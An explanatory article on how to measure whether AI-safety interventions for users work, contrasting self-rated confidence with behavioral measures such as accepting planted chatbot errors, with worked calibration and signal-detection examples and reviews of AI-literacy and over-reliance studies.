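# Self-reported confidence and behavior as measures of whether AI safety interventions work

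## What is the difference between measuring confidence and measuring behavior?

People who use AI chatbots run the risk of believing wrong answers, because the systems state errors in the same fluent prose as facts. Schools, employers, governments and AI companies try to lower that risk in three main ways. They teach people: the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI at Work* (2026), for instance, is a staff course on how AI works, what to watch out for and how to use it safely. They show warnings, such as a line under the chat window that says the system can make mistakes. And they publish model cards, documents that state an AI model's intended uses, test results and limits. (Among engineers, "training" usually means fitting a model to data. Here it means teaching people.)

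Researchers can measure the success of such an intervention with self-reports, by asking participants afterwards how confident they feel, how far they trust the AI or what they plan to do. They can also use a behavioral measure, such as recording what participants do when a chatbot gives them a wrong answer.

Measures of confidence and behavior can give very different results, as they did in a course at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (Gogovi, 2026) describes the thirteen-week course, which taught students to review academic literature with chatbots and other AI tools. Much of the teaching concerned hallucinations, which are facts and citations that an AI system makes up. In the first and last weeks, students rated their confidence in detecting hallucinations from 1 to 5. The average rose from 2.88 to 4.08, a very large change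 by the usual standards of educational research.

We can't tell from the ratings whether these students now catch more invented citations. Gogovi's outcome evidence includes no exercise in which students looked for planted errors, and no comparison group that didn't take the course. The two items labeled "skills assessment", on checking AI output and on crediting AI help, are also students' ratings of themselves. Gogovi acknowledges this, calling self-reported confidence a proxy for competence. The students may well have improved, but they may also have learned in the meantime what the word "hallucination" covers, in which case they were rating something different in the last week than in the first.

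The course did produce some evidence of behavior. Students logged every use of AI, including the errors they found, and according to Gogovi, they reported fewer errors as their prompts grew more detailed. Better prompts may have produced better answers, or students may have overlooked more errors. Somebody would have to know how many errors the answers actually contained to tell which.

### From satisfaction to harm

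The most direct measure of a safety intervention is the harm it prevents. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, mention lawyers who filed a court brief with six citations to cases that a chatbot had made up. A course for lawyers has worked if fewer of them do this. But serious harms are rare for any one user, so detecting a change in their rate takes a very large study. Suppose one user in a thousand comes to serious harm in a year by following a wrong answer, and a course halves the rate. A trial would need about 47,000 people with the course and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. So researchers measure something that comes earlier and hope it rises and falls with the harm.

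Professional trainers have used a framework for these earlier measures since 1959, when Don Kirkpatrick began publishing on it under four headings: reaction, learning, behavior and results. He did not call them levels, according to *The Kirkpatrick Four Levels* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2009), but everybody else now does. Reaction is how favorable, engaging and relevant people find the training. Learning is what they take away from it, behavior is what they apply once they are back at work, and results are the outcomes the organization wanted. The table compares Kirkpatrick's levels with a finer list of measures, ordered from the most distant from harm to harm itself.

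| Outcome measure | Example, for a course on chatbot errors | Kirkpatrick level |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | "How valuable was this course?" | 1, reaction |
| Self-rated confidence or trust | "How confident are you that you can detect an error?" | 2, learning |
| Knowledge test | A quiz question on why chatbots invent citations | 2, learning |
| Stated intention | "How likely are you to check citations in future?" | 2, learning |
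| Conduct in an experiment | Share of planted errors that a person accepts | 2, learning (a demonstration of skill) |
| Conduct in ordinary life | Whether the person checks citations at work | 3, behavior |
| Harm avoided | Fewer false citations in filed briefs | 4, results |

Level 2 takes up four of the seven rows, so a trainer who says that a course did well "at Level 2" might have watched people catch planted errors, or might only have asked them how they felt. *New World Level 2* (Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick, 2010) deliberately widened the level, which already covered knowledge, skills and attitude, by adding two self-reports, confidence ("I believe I can successfully apply this in my job") and commitment (willingness to try).

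Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick argue for the addition with the story of Brian, an insurance salesman whose company promoted him to lead a team of twelve. Brian enjoyed his management training, passed the knowledge tests and practiced the skills in videotaped role-plays. Back at work he avoided coaching people who had recently been his peers, and his unit's sales suffered. Kirkpatrick and Kirkpatrick conclude that his trainers should have attended to his confidence and commitment too. They may be right, but by their account Brian was excited about being a leader when the training ended, and he might have rated his confidence nine out of ten. The story shows that people can do well in training and then behave poorly at work, but it gives no reason to think that one more classroom question would have predicted Brian's behavior. *The Kirkpatrick Model*, by Kirkpatrick Partners, the firm that now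 teaches the method, grants that favorable reactions are not sufficient to tell whether behavior will change. It still describes confidence and commitment as "early predictors" of what people do later, a claim that has to be tested with data.

The measures in the middle rows of the table also have weaknesses. Nobody can pass a knowledge test by feeling capable, but a test can be too easy. Princeton CITP's *Make America AI Ready*, a review of an AI course by the university's technology policy center, criticizes quiz questions that pair one obviously correct answer with absurd alternatives, such as "AI likes making things up to test you." A person who knows that chatbots invent citations may also still paste an invented one into a paper.

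Stated intention is more closely tied to harm than confidence is, because it concerns a particular future act, but it is still a self-report. Most of the Lehigh students (88%) said they were likely or very likely to apply their new skills in later research. People's accounts of what they have already done are not much more reliable. Gogovi had students describe their research process without AI-generated text. Those who had let the AI run the process wrote accounts that were vague, generic or wrong about which checks they had made.

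Measuring behavior instead of self-reported confidence involves a tradeoff between knowing which answers are wrong and observing people in realistic conditions. An experimenter who plants errors can count how many each person accepts, but the participants know they are in a study, and their choices often have little consequence. In ordinary life the consequences are real, but no one has marked which of the chatbot's answers are right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people use chatbots over many turns and keep some parts of an answer while dropping others, which makes it hard to define what counts as accepting an answer.

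Behavior can be measured, at least in part. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* that evaluations of AI literacy training for educators rely largely on self-report, knowledge tests or interviews. They instead analyzed more than 17,000 messages exchanged with chatbots that 87 educators had built during such a course. The logs let them compare the situations educators tested before release with those users later brought. Because they had no record from before the course, they could describe what educators did after the training but not what the training changed.

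### Four things called confidence

Researchers use "confidence" for at least four attitudes, and a different fact determines whether each one is accurate. The differences among these attitudes are as large as those within Level 2.

The Lehigh students rated their confidence in a general skill, and to check such a rating, a researcher has to test the same skill. Confidence in a single answer is narrower, as in "I am 80% sure that this citation is real." It is also the easiest to check, because the citation either exists or doesn't. Over many such statements, the researcher can measure calibration, which is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Confidence in the AI is what most researchers call trust, and they can check it against how often the AI is right on the task at hand. People can also have confidence in the intervention itself, as when they call a course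 valuable, feel that they have understood a model card, or assume that a chatbot with a warning must be safer to use. Researchers can check that confidence against the intervention's actual effect.

These attitudes need not change together. A good lesson on hallucinations should lower the trust of people who believed everything a chatbot told them, but it is less obvious how it should affect their confidence in themselves. Gogovi remarks that a small drop among students who arrived overconfident would be desirable. If both a rise and a drop can be good, the direction of the change is hard to interpret without also measuring skill. However, *Good News about Bad News*, a study of an online game that teaches players how fake news works, presents a boost in confidence in its subtitle as an achievement of the game, alongside "cognitive immunity".

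### Trust and reliance

Researchers often use trust as a proxy for behavior. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental papers, treats trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a system will help in an uncertain situation, and reliance as the observable behavior of taking the AI's advice. People can rely on a system they distrust because they are short of time or have no alternative. They can also trust a system and still do the work themselves.

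Reliance is neither good nor bad until one knows whether the advice was right. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong, as when a programmer puts AI-written code with a security hole into a product. Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right. Ibrahim and colleagues stress that over-reliance is an action and not a feeling, from which it follows that no rating of trust, however high, is itself a case of it. The basic rates are simple fractions:

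over-reliance rate = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

under-reliance rate = right answers rejected ÷ all right answers

Finer metrics also take account of what the person would have answered without the AI.

### One set of answers, scored several ways

An invented example shows how these measures relate and how they can mislead. Dana reads twenty chatbot answers, ten right and ten wrong, and accepts or rejects each one. She accepts nine of the right answers and six of the wrong ones, so her under-reliance rate is 10% and her over-reliance rate is 60%. Thirteen of her twenty verdicts (65%) are correct: nine acceptances and four rejections. Each time, she says she is 80% sure of her verdict.

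Overconfidence is average stated confidence minus actual accuracy, when the difference is positive. For Dana that is 80 − 65 = 15 percentage points.

The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² across individual verdicts, where p is the stated confidence as a proportion and o is 1 if the verdict was correct and 0 if it was not. Lower scores are better. Each of Dana's thirteen correct verdicts contributes (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of her seven mistakes contributes (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64, for a total of 5.0 and an average of 0.25. Someone who said "50%" every time would also score 0.25, so by this measure Dana's claims to be 80% sure are no more useful. The Brier score improves both when people become more accurate and when their confidence fits their accuracy better, so it is a useful summary but not a pure measure of calibration.

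Neither number reveals what sort of mistakes Dana makes. For that, researchers borrow from signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists first developed for experiments on perception. Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, apply it to people who judge headlines true or false, and the same arithmetic works for chatbot answers. Let H, the hit rate, be the share of right answers that a person accepts, and let FA, the false-alarm rate, be the share of wrong answers that she accepts. Then

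d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −[z(H) + z(FA)] ÷ 2

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal (bell) curve. For example, z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28 and z(0.6) is about 0.25. The index d′ ("d-prime") measures discernment, the ability to tell true from false, and is zero for someone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often. The index c measures response bias, a general readiness to believe (negative values) or to doubt (positive values). Dana's d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03, which indicates some discernment, and her c is −(1.28 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = −0.77, which indicates a strong lean toward believing.

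(The function has no finite value at 0 or 1, so a perfect record would break the formulas. Puebla and colleagues replace a proportion of 0 with 1/(2N) and a proportion of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items. With ten items that means 0.05 and 0.95.)

Dana next takes one of two imaginary lessons. In the suspicion lesson, a teacher shows her a series of alarming chatbot failures. In the checking lesson, she learns how to look up a citation. She then judges twenty new answers, again half right and half wrong.

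| | Before | After the suspicion lesson | After the checking lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 10) | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Correct verdicts (of 20) | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 90% | 80% |
| Overconfidence | 15 points | 25 points | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Over-reliance rate | 60% | 10% | 30% |
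| Under-reliance rate | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Discernment, d′ | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.81 |
| Response bias, c | −0.77 | +0.77 | −0.38 |

After the suspicion lesson, Dana is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. She makes as many mistakes as before, but now she doubts nearly everything, including six of the ten right answers. An evaluator who asks only about confidence will still prefer this lesson, because it raised her confidence by ten points, and will conclude that the checking lesson did nothing. An evaluator who counts only the wrong answers she believes will also prefer the suspicion lesson, because that number fell from six to one.

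A study of behavior needs to measure how people respond to right answers as well as wrong ones, because otherwise it can't distinguish discernment from blanket doubt. This problem also arises in media-literacy research. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reached the conclusion in its title by reanalyzing earlier studies with signal-detection methods. However, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports that a briefing made people more skeptical of false claims but not of true ones, although their average discernment did not improve significantly.

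After the checking lesson, Dana's confidence doesn't show which of her verdicts are wrong. She says 80% about every verdict and is right 80% of the time, so her calibration is perfect on average, but she is as confident in the four verdicts she gets wrong as in the rest. *Discrimination in measures of knowledge monitoring accuracy* separates these two properties. A bias index measures whether people are over- or underconfident overall, and a separate index measures whether they are more confident in their correct answers than in their incorrect ones.

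Whether Dana should doubt everything depends on how often the chatbot is wrong and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Half of the answers in the example are wrong, which is far worse than most people would tolerate from a chatbot. Suppose instead that 90 answers in 100 are right and that Dana's rates of acceptance stay the same. She judges 85 of the 100 correctly before any lesson, 45 after the suspicion lesson, and 88 after the checking lesson. The suspicion lesson stops her from believing five wrong answers but makes her reject 45 more right ones. It therefore helps only if believing a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That might be true for a nurse checking drug doses, but it almost certainly isn't for someone asking a chatbot to explain a spreadsheet formula.

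## How closely do people's ratings of themselves match what they can do?

Self-ratings are easy to collect, and they would be good enough for judging a course if people who rated themselves higher also performed better. To check this, researchers give the same people a self-rating and a test and calculate the correlation between the two, r, which ranges from −1 to 1. If r were 1, a person's score could be worked out from their rating, and if r were 0, the rating would not help predict it. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so if r is .2, self-ratings account for 4% of the variation in test scores.

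### Ratings and tests of AI literacy

AI literacy usually means the ability to understand, use and critically evaluate AI systems. Until recently, researchers measured it mostly by asking people to rate their own. Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, found 16 scales, of which 13 were self-reports and three tested performance. Few developers had checked whether scores change when people's ability does, and none had estimated measurement error. So if the average self-rating rises by half a point after a course, an evaluator can't look up whether that is more than measurement error.

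Several objective tests have appeared since then. *Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) describes a 20-question test of generative AI literacy called GLAT and a 26-question test for adults, among others. Researchers have been slow to adopt them. *On the Measurement of AI Literacy Among Students in Higher Education*, a review of 39 studies, found that few used objective tests or mixed methods and that the most popular instrument was a self-rating scale.

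Markus, Carolus and Wienrich (2025), in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy*, compared self-ratings with test scores among 514 adults in Germany. Participants took a long multiple-choice test, from which the researchers selected the 51 questions of a test called AICOS. They then filled in the short form of the Meta AI Literacy Scale, published by Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) in *MAILS*, on which people rate from 0 to 10 abilities such as weighing the advantages and disadvantages of using an AI. The correlation between self-ratings and test scores was .04, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test itself seems to have worked, since scores correlated at .58 with twelve questions from earlier tests and people with a background in computer science did better than the rest.

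Koch, Carolus and colleagues (2024) found a somewhat closer match in an earlier study, *Meta AI literacy scale*. They gave 120 German adults the full questionnaire and a 30-question knowledge test, and self-ratings correlated with test scores at .21. With so few people, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .03 to .38. The correlation was .25 for people's ratings of how well they know and understand AI, but only .12 for ratings of how well they can detect it. It was highest, at .41, for ratings of how well they regulate their emotions.

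Koch and colleagues took their correlation of .21 as support for the self-rating, because it showed that the self-rating overlapped with objective knowledge. Markus and colleagues took their correlation of .04 as support for the AICOS test, because by their criterion a correlation of .20 or less meant that the test measured something other than people's opinion of themselves. The two teams share members, and each reading is defensible, but together they mean that almost any result would have counted in favor of one instrument or the other. For someone choosing a measure for a course, the size of the correlations is a better guide, and even the higher one accounts for only about 4% of the differences in people's scores.

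*How to Assess AI Literacy* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found weak correlations between self-rated and tested abilities among 288 teachers and trainee teachers in Taiwan. The study built both measures from the same framework to guard against a mismatch caused by their covering different topics. The test questions described practical situations. One, for instance, asked which of four classroom tasks calls for a high "temperature", the setting that makes a chatbot's output more varied. The twelve correlations between the four self-rated abilities and the three tested ones ranged from .07 to .24. Teachers' ratings of their skill in using AI correlated at .10 with their scores on practical and ethical use.

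Zhang and colleagues also sorted the teachers into six statistical profiles. In one, 43 teachers combined high self-ratings with low scores, and in another, 59 teachers combined low self-ratings with roughly average scores. A weak correlation between ratings and scores is enough to produce such groups, so overestimators and underestimators may not be distinct types of people. If ratings and scores follow bell curves and correlate at .15, about 23% of people will rate themselves above average and score below it, and another 23% will do the reverse. With no correlation, each figure would be 25%.

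The study also does not settle whether earlier AI education makes people better judges of their own abilities. Zhang and colleagues report overestimation only among teachers with such education in their results, but write in their discussion that it was milder in that group than among teachers without it.

Verí pooled the three available correlations between total scores, from the two German studies above and a later study of a 12-question version of AICOS. The result was .055, with a 95% interval from −.05 to .16. The evidence is thinner than the combined sample of 2,765 people suggests, because all three studies come from one research program and use versions of one questionnaire. The largest study supplies 77% of the weight, and its figures are inconsistent. It reports a correlation of .05 with a p-value of .11, but with 2,131 people the p-value should be about .02. A p-value of .11 would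 fit about 1,000 people, so the correlation may include only half the sample, or one of the numbers may be a misprint. The correlation is tiny in either case. The Taiwanese results suggest that self-ratings on other questionnaires in other countries may match ability slightly better, but that question is more open.

### Estimating a result instead of an ability

Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses on skills from schoolwork to sport and found an average correlation of .29 between self-assessment and performance. The correlation was higher when people assessed a specific skill rather than a broad one, and when the task was familiar or simple. "AI literacy" is broad and new to most people, so their ratings of it may be less accurate.

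A survey of Canadian adults gives an idea of how much the wording of the question matters. In an appendix to *Conditional Endorsement*, Das, Leduc and Guha (2026) analyze the answers of 10,455 people who had just taken a test of literacy, numeracy and problem solving. They estimated what share of the questions they had got right, choosing one of five bands from "20% or less" to "81–100%". Most were optimistic, with 69% choosing one of the top two bands. Still, the odds of choosing a higher band roughly quadrupled with each additional standard deviation of measured skill. In the paper's statistical model, this implies a correlation of about .6 between skill and the confidence behind people's choice of band.

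Das and colleagues nonetheless call the relationship loose, because adults of similar skill placed themselves in several different bands. But it is far closer than any in the AI studies. A fresh reminder of their limits can't explain why the Canadians' self-ratings matched their skill more closely, because the Germans who took the AICOS questions had also just finished a long test when they rated themselves. The difference may be that the Germans rated how good they are with AI in general, whereas the Canadians estimated a result. That fits what Zell and Krizan found about specific questions, but the two groups took tests of very different things, so the comparison is only suggestive.

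### From questionnaires to conduct

Psychologists who study self-control and risk-taking have repeatedly found that questionnaires also correlate weakly with what people do in behavioral tasks. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) argues that this is partly because of the tasks. Many laboratory tasks became popular because nearly everybody responds to them in the same way, which makes them good for experiments but bad for ranking people. The two methods also measure different things, since people report on a questionnaire how they usually behave across all the situations they can remember, while a task records what they do in one artificial situation when told to try. A disagreement between the two therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the questionnaire is wrong.

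For safety training, though, self-reports need to predict conduct, and their record there is mixed. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?*, collected 47 experiments in which an intervention strengthened people's intentions compared with a control group. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations, but behavior changed by only 0.36. A course that leaves people much more determined to check citations has therefore probably changed their conduct too, but by a good deal less than their answers on the feedback form would suggest. These averages cover only interventions that did change intentions, tested on behaviors such as exercise and condom use, so the ratio may not be the same for checking a chatbot.

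Computer security is a closer parallel, because the careful act is also a side task that interrupts what the person is trying to do. Wash, Rader and Fennell (2017), in *Can People Self-Report Security Accurately?*, recorded the computer use of 122 people for six weeks and also asked them about their security habits. Their reports correlated with the logs for only a small number of behaviors, mostly ones that require a specific, regular action from the user. This casts doubt on self-reports in response to questions like "How often do you verify what the AI tells you?", because people don't verify at a fixed time or in a fixed way, and they are unlikely to remember the answers they didn't check.

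### Why the correlations are low

People rate themselves against different standards. Suppose two office workers score 20 and 30 on a test of AI knowledge, and two engineers score 40 and 50. Each person compares themselves with their colleague, so the lower scorer in each pair gives a self-rating of 4 and the higher scorer gives a 7. Within each workplace, the ratings correlate perfectly with the scores. Across all four people, the correlation is only .45, because the better office worker rates herself above an engineer who scored higher than she did. Asking people how many questions they answered correctly avoids this problem, because the number doesn't depend on whom they compare themselves with.

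Chance also lowers correlations. Reliability is the share of the differences in people's scores that is not due to chance, and it puts a ceiling on how high a correlation can go:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

If a questionnaire has a reliability of .8 and a single behavioral task has one of .3, even a perfect relationship between the traits they measure will show up as a correlation of only .49. Single tasks are often this unreliable. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-standing finding from educational testing that performance on one task only weakly predicts performance on another. Reaching a reliability of .8 would take about ten such tasks, by the standard formula for lengthening a test. So when a study of AI training tests people with a single planted error, a low correlation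 between their confidence and their performance is weak evidence about how well they know their own abilities.

Measurement error explains little of the weak correlation in the AICOS result. Internal consistency, a common estimate of reliability, was .83 for the test and .77 for the self-rating. Correcting for both raises the correlation from .04 to .05.

Another problem is that some questions have an obviously respectable answer. For example, the Taiwanese teachers rated the statement "I am always cautious about the misuse of AI technology," which few teachers would want to disagree with. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that when students rated their own AI literacy, 67% agreed with the statements about ethics and nobody disagreed. Answers this similar can't correlate with much because they hardly distinguish one person from another.

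Flaws in the tests also explain some of the mismatch between self-ratings and scores. Bogart, Warrier and colleagues (2025), in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, examined the knowledge test used by Koch and colleagues and found questions with outdated official answers. One treated humans as better than AI at proving mathematical theorems, and another treated them as better at understanding irony. Well-informed people lose points on such questions, which weakens the correlation with self-ratings even if people judge their own knowledge accurately.

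### When training changes the scale

The studies above compare different people at one moment, but someone evaluating a course wants to know whether a rise in a person's rating means that the person has improved. Self-ratings could, in principle, be better at measuring this change. Someone who compares herself with her colleagues before the course will probably do so afterwards too, so her choice of standard cancels out. Ratings could therefore follow each person's progress even if they correlate only weakly with ability across people.

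But training can change the standard people use to rate themselves, as it may have done for the Lehigh students. A student who has only heard that chatbots "sometimes make mistakes" may give herself 4 out of 5 for detecting them. After she learns about invented citations, misquoted sources and real papers that don't support the claim, she is better at detecting errors but gives herself a 3. George Howard and his colleagues described this in the late 1970s and called it response shift. It can also raise ratings, when a course makes a task look simpler than it is. Using AI may also change how capable people feel, with or without a course.

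Howard's remedy was to ask people at the end of training to rate both their current skill and how good they now think they were at the start. Since people give both ratings with the same understanding of the skill, the difference should be free of response shift. Many trainers use this method, and it tends to show larger gains than ratings taken before and after training.

A larger self-reported gain is not always a more accurate one. In *Getting What You Want by Revising What You Had*, Conway and Ross (1984) randomly assigned students to a study-skills program or a waiting list. Afterwards, those who had taken the program remembered their original self-ratings as lower than they had been, while those on the waiting list showed no such bias. The program had not improved anyone's grades. It seems that people who have put effort into a course expect to have improved, and if they see no improvement,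 they remember their earlier ability as worse than it was. Trainers can compare self-ratings from before and after a course, or ask people afterwards to recall where they started, but either method can mislead. Only measuring performance before and after, and comparing the change with that of an untrained group, can show how misleading the self-ratings are.

### How subtraction produces overconfident beginners

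The Dunning-Kruger effect is the idea that the least competent people overestimate themselves most because they lack the competence to notice their mistakes. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), which introduced the idea, participants who scored at the 12th percentile on average placed themselves at the 62nd. Zhang and colleagues suggest the effect as a possible reason for the gap between teachers' self-ratings and their scores. If it applied to AI, people running training that teaches only a little would need to watch for overconfident beginners in particular.

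The usual evidence is a subtraction. Researchers take each person's self-rating, subtract the test score, and find that the difference is largest among those who scored lowest. The trouble is that this happens even when skill has no influence whatever on how people rate themselves. Suppose that everyone, skilled or not, makes a guess about their rank, and that the guesses average out at the 62nd percentile:

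| Group by test score | Average actual percentile | Average self-estimate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 12.5 | 62 | +49.5 |
| Second quarter | 37.5 | 62 | +24.5 |
| Third quarter | 62.5 | 62 | −0.5 |
| Top quarter | 87.5 | 62 | −25.5 |

All four groups know equally little about themselves, even though the people in the bottom row look modest and those in the top row look deluded. The apparent difference is due to regression to the mean. When two measures correlate imperfectly, people who are extreme on one are, on average, less extreme on the other. If both measures are standardized, the correlation between the difference (rating minus test score) and the test score is −√((1 − r) ÷ 2), where r is the correlation between rating and test. With Verí's estimate of .055 for r, it is −.69. A researcher could mistake this for a strong psychological effect, but it follows mathematically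 from the weak correlation between rating and test.

In the table, people in the lowest quarter do overestimate themselves. But the numbers don't show that incompetence is the cause, since the best performers are also just guessing. In Kruger and Dunning's studies, the best performers did rate themselves somewhat higher than the worst, so their ratings weren't pure guesswork. On a real test, luck makes the gap look larger. If two people of equal ability both expect to get 60% and one has a bad day and gets 50%, subtracting his score from his estimate makes him look overconfident.

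None of this biases the average overconfidence of a whole group, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. The bias appears when researchers sort people by the same score they subtract from their self-ratings. They can avoid it by sorting people with one test and measuring overconfidence with another. Das and colleagues reject difference scores for this reason, and instead compare each person's estimate with the estimates of others with the same measured skill. Their method can show who overrates themselves at a given level of skill, but not whether weak performers as a group do. They classed 12.1% of men and 8.3% of women as overconfident. Self-reported effort was the best predictor of overconfidence, which rose from 4.3% among those who reported trying least to 15.6% among those who reported trying hardest.

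A correlation between self-ratings and scores doesn't measure overconfidence. *The Pedagogy of AI Mistakes* reports a correlation of −.39 between students' self-ratings and their scores on five questions, and interprets it as a possible sign of overestimation. The reported p-value of about .21 implies roughly a dozen students, so the correlation may be due to chance. Even a reliable negative correlation would show only that students who rated themselves higher tended to score lower, and all of them could still have underestimated their scores.

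Selecting people for training because they seem overconfident can make a course look more effective than it is. If a company trains the employees who scored as most overconfident and tests them again, their measured overconfidence will shrink on average even if the course is useless, because some of them were just unlucky on the first test.

### A knowledge test is not conduct either

Some evidence suggests that knowledge tests would be an improvement on self-ratings. According to Verí, scores on one such test, the GLAT, predicted how well people did on tasks with generative AI better than their ratings of their own proficiency with ChatGPT did. But Markus and colleagues warn that knowledge is often only weakly related to behavior, and they call for behavioral measures.

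A small study of a U.S. Navy robotics program illustrates how a knowledge test can miss what a course teaches. Bogart and colleagues gave 13 trainees a set of modules on using AI, with a short quiz before and after each. Quiz scores rose clearly, but scores on a general AI literacy test did not rise significantly. The trainees then entered a competition with practical tasks, such as photographing and labeling objects to train an image-recognition model. The competition also included a multiple-choice test about realistic naval situations. Scores on this test correlated at .61 with how well the trainees' image models worked, compared with .43 for the general test. The general test correlated more strongly with performance on another task, collecting a set of training images, at .51 compared with .39.

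These correlations come from ten people, far too few to rank the two tests. Bogart and colleagues also gave the scenario test only once, after the training, so they can't tell whether it would have detected an improvement. And people taking the test choose among described actions, which is easier than noticing during an ordinary working day that they have to make a choice.

Self-reports can match behavior more closely when the questions are about specific habits. Verí describes a 13-item questionnaire on critical thinking in AI use, which covers verifying and reflecting on AI output. People who scored higher also judged claims more accurately in a fact-checking task with a chatbot. The developers could establish this link only because they also observed how people performed on the task.

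A person who is tested while using an AI may let it do the work. If a chatbot alone can complete 70% of the tasks in a test, someone who pastes in every question and copies every answer will score about 70%. Peh and colleagues, who are designing a practical test of AI use, call the chatbot's solo success rate the "AI floor" and recommend measuring it before giving the test to anyone. For a safety course, the most informative tasks are those the chatbot gets wrong, because a person who just copies its answer will fail them.

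## Does using AI change how confident people feel?

Using a chatbot can raise people's confidence as well as their test scores, so their confidence after a safety course may not show whether the course worked. Suppose a company surveys its staff, teaches them to use a chatbot safely, and surveys them again a month later. If using the chatbot during that month makes them more confident, their second ratings will be higher even if the course taught them nothing.

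The company could compare its trainees with colleagues who used the chatbot as much but didn't take the course. This accounts for the boost in confidence from using the chatbot only if the course doesn't change how people use it, and safety courses often try to change that.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Only some people had access to AI advice. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up its answers, and it was wrong almost every time.

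In the first experiment, participants could send each question to the model. About a tenth of their requests failed, so the later experiments used recorded answers. Experiments 2 to 4 also paid half of the participants for accuracy. These participants gained ten cents for a correct answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. In Experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared next to every question whether people wanted it or not.

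| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI → with AI | Correct, without AI → with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | No | 36% → 6% | not scored |
| 1b | No | 44% → 3% | not scored |
| 2 | No | 17% → 1% | 28% → 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% → 2% | 33% → 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% → 2% | 28% → 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% → 8% | 27% → 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% → 1% | 27% → 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% → 7% | 27% → 14% |

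Across the unpaid groups, people with the AI got 9.2% of the questions right, while people without it got 27.5% right. The people with the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have accepted a wrong answer from the AI on questions they would otherwise have answered correctly.

Participants rated their confidence only in Experiment 2, on a scale from 0 to 100 after each question. Among paid participants, average confidence nearly doubled with the AI, from 37.7 to 73.5. Among unpaid participants, it rose even more, from 29.6 to 75.9. If we read the ratings as percentages, the unpaid participants without AI were well calibrated on average, with 29.6% confidence and 28% correct answers. Those with AI were overconfident by 66 percentage points.

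Paying people had some of the effects a safety intervention should have. In Experiment 2, paid participants consulted the AI a little less often (4.9 times out of six, compared with 5.4) and got 17% of the answers right instead of 10%. In Experiments 3 and 4, which reminded people of the payment at every question, those with the AI also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less than people without it. But in Experiment 2 the confidence of people with the AI only went from 75.9 to 73.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance, so an evaluator who measured only confidence would have missed the improvement.

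A course that persuaded people to stop consulting the AI might look like a failure if it were judged by self-reported confidence. If half of the unpaid participants with AI had behaved like those without it, average confidence would have fallen from 76 to 53, and the share of correct answers would have risen from 10% to 19%.

Asking about confidence may also have changed what people did. Participants without AI or payment declined to answer 17% of the questions in Experiment 2, but between 32% and 44% in the other experiments. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that having to rate confidence in each answer encouraged people to guess, and they dropped the ratings from the later experiments.

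### What an AI that is nearly always wrong can show

Accepting an AI's answers makes sense when it is usually right, and someone who stops saying "I don't know" may have learned something. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out this explanation by choosing questions that the AI gets wrong. Their experiments show that people often fail to recognize such errors and can become very confident in the wrong answers.

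The experiments can't show how much AI use harms accuracy in general, because the researchers deliberately used questions that the AI tended to get wrong. They also tried three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which all failed on the hardest question but were often right on the rest. The results don't show that participants were unreasonable, either. Nobody told them that the AI was nearly always wrong, and people who had found chatbots reliable elsewhere had some reason to trust this one. Because the AI gave almost no right answers, the experiments measure over-reliance but not how well participants could tell right answers from wrong ones.

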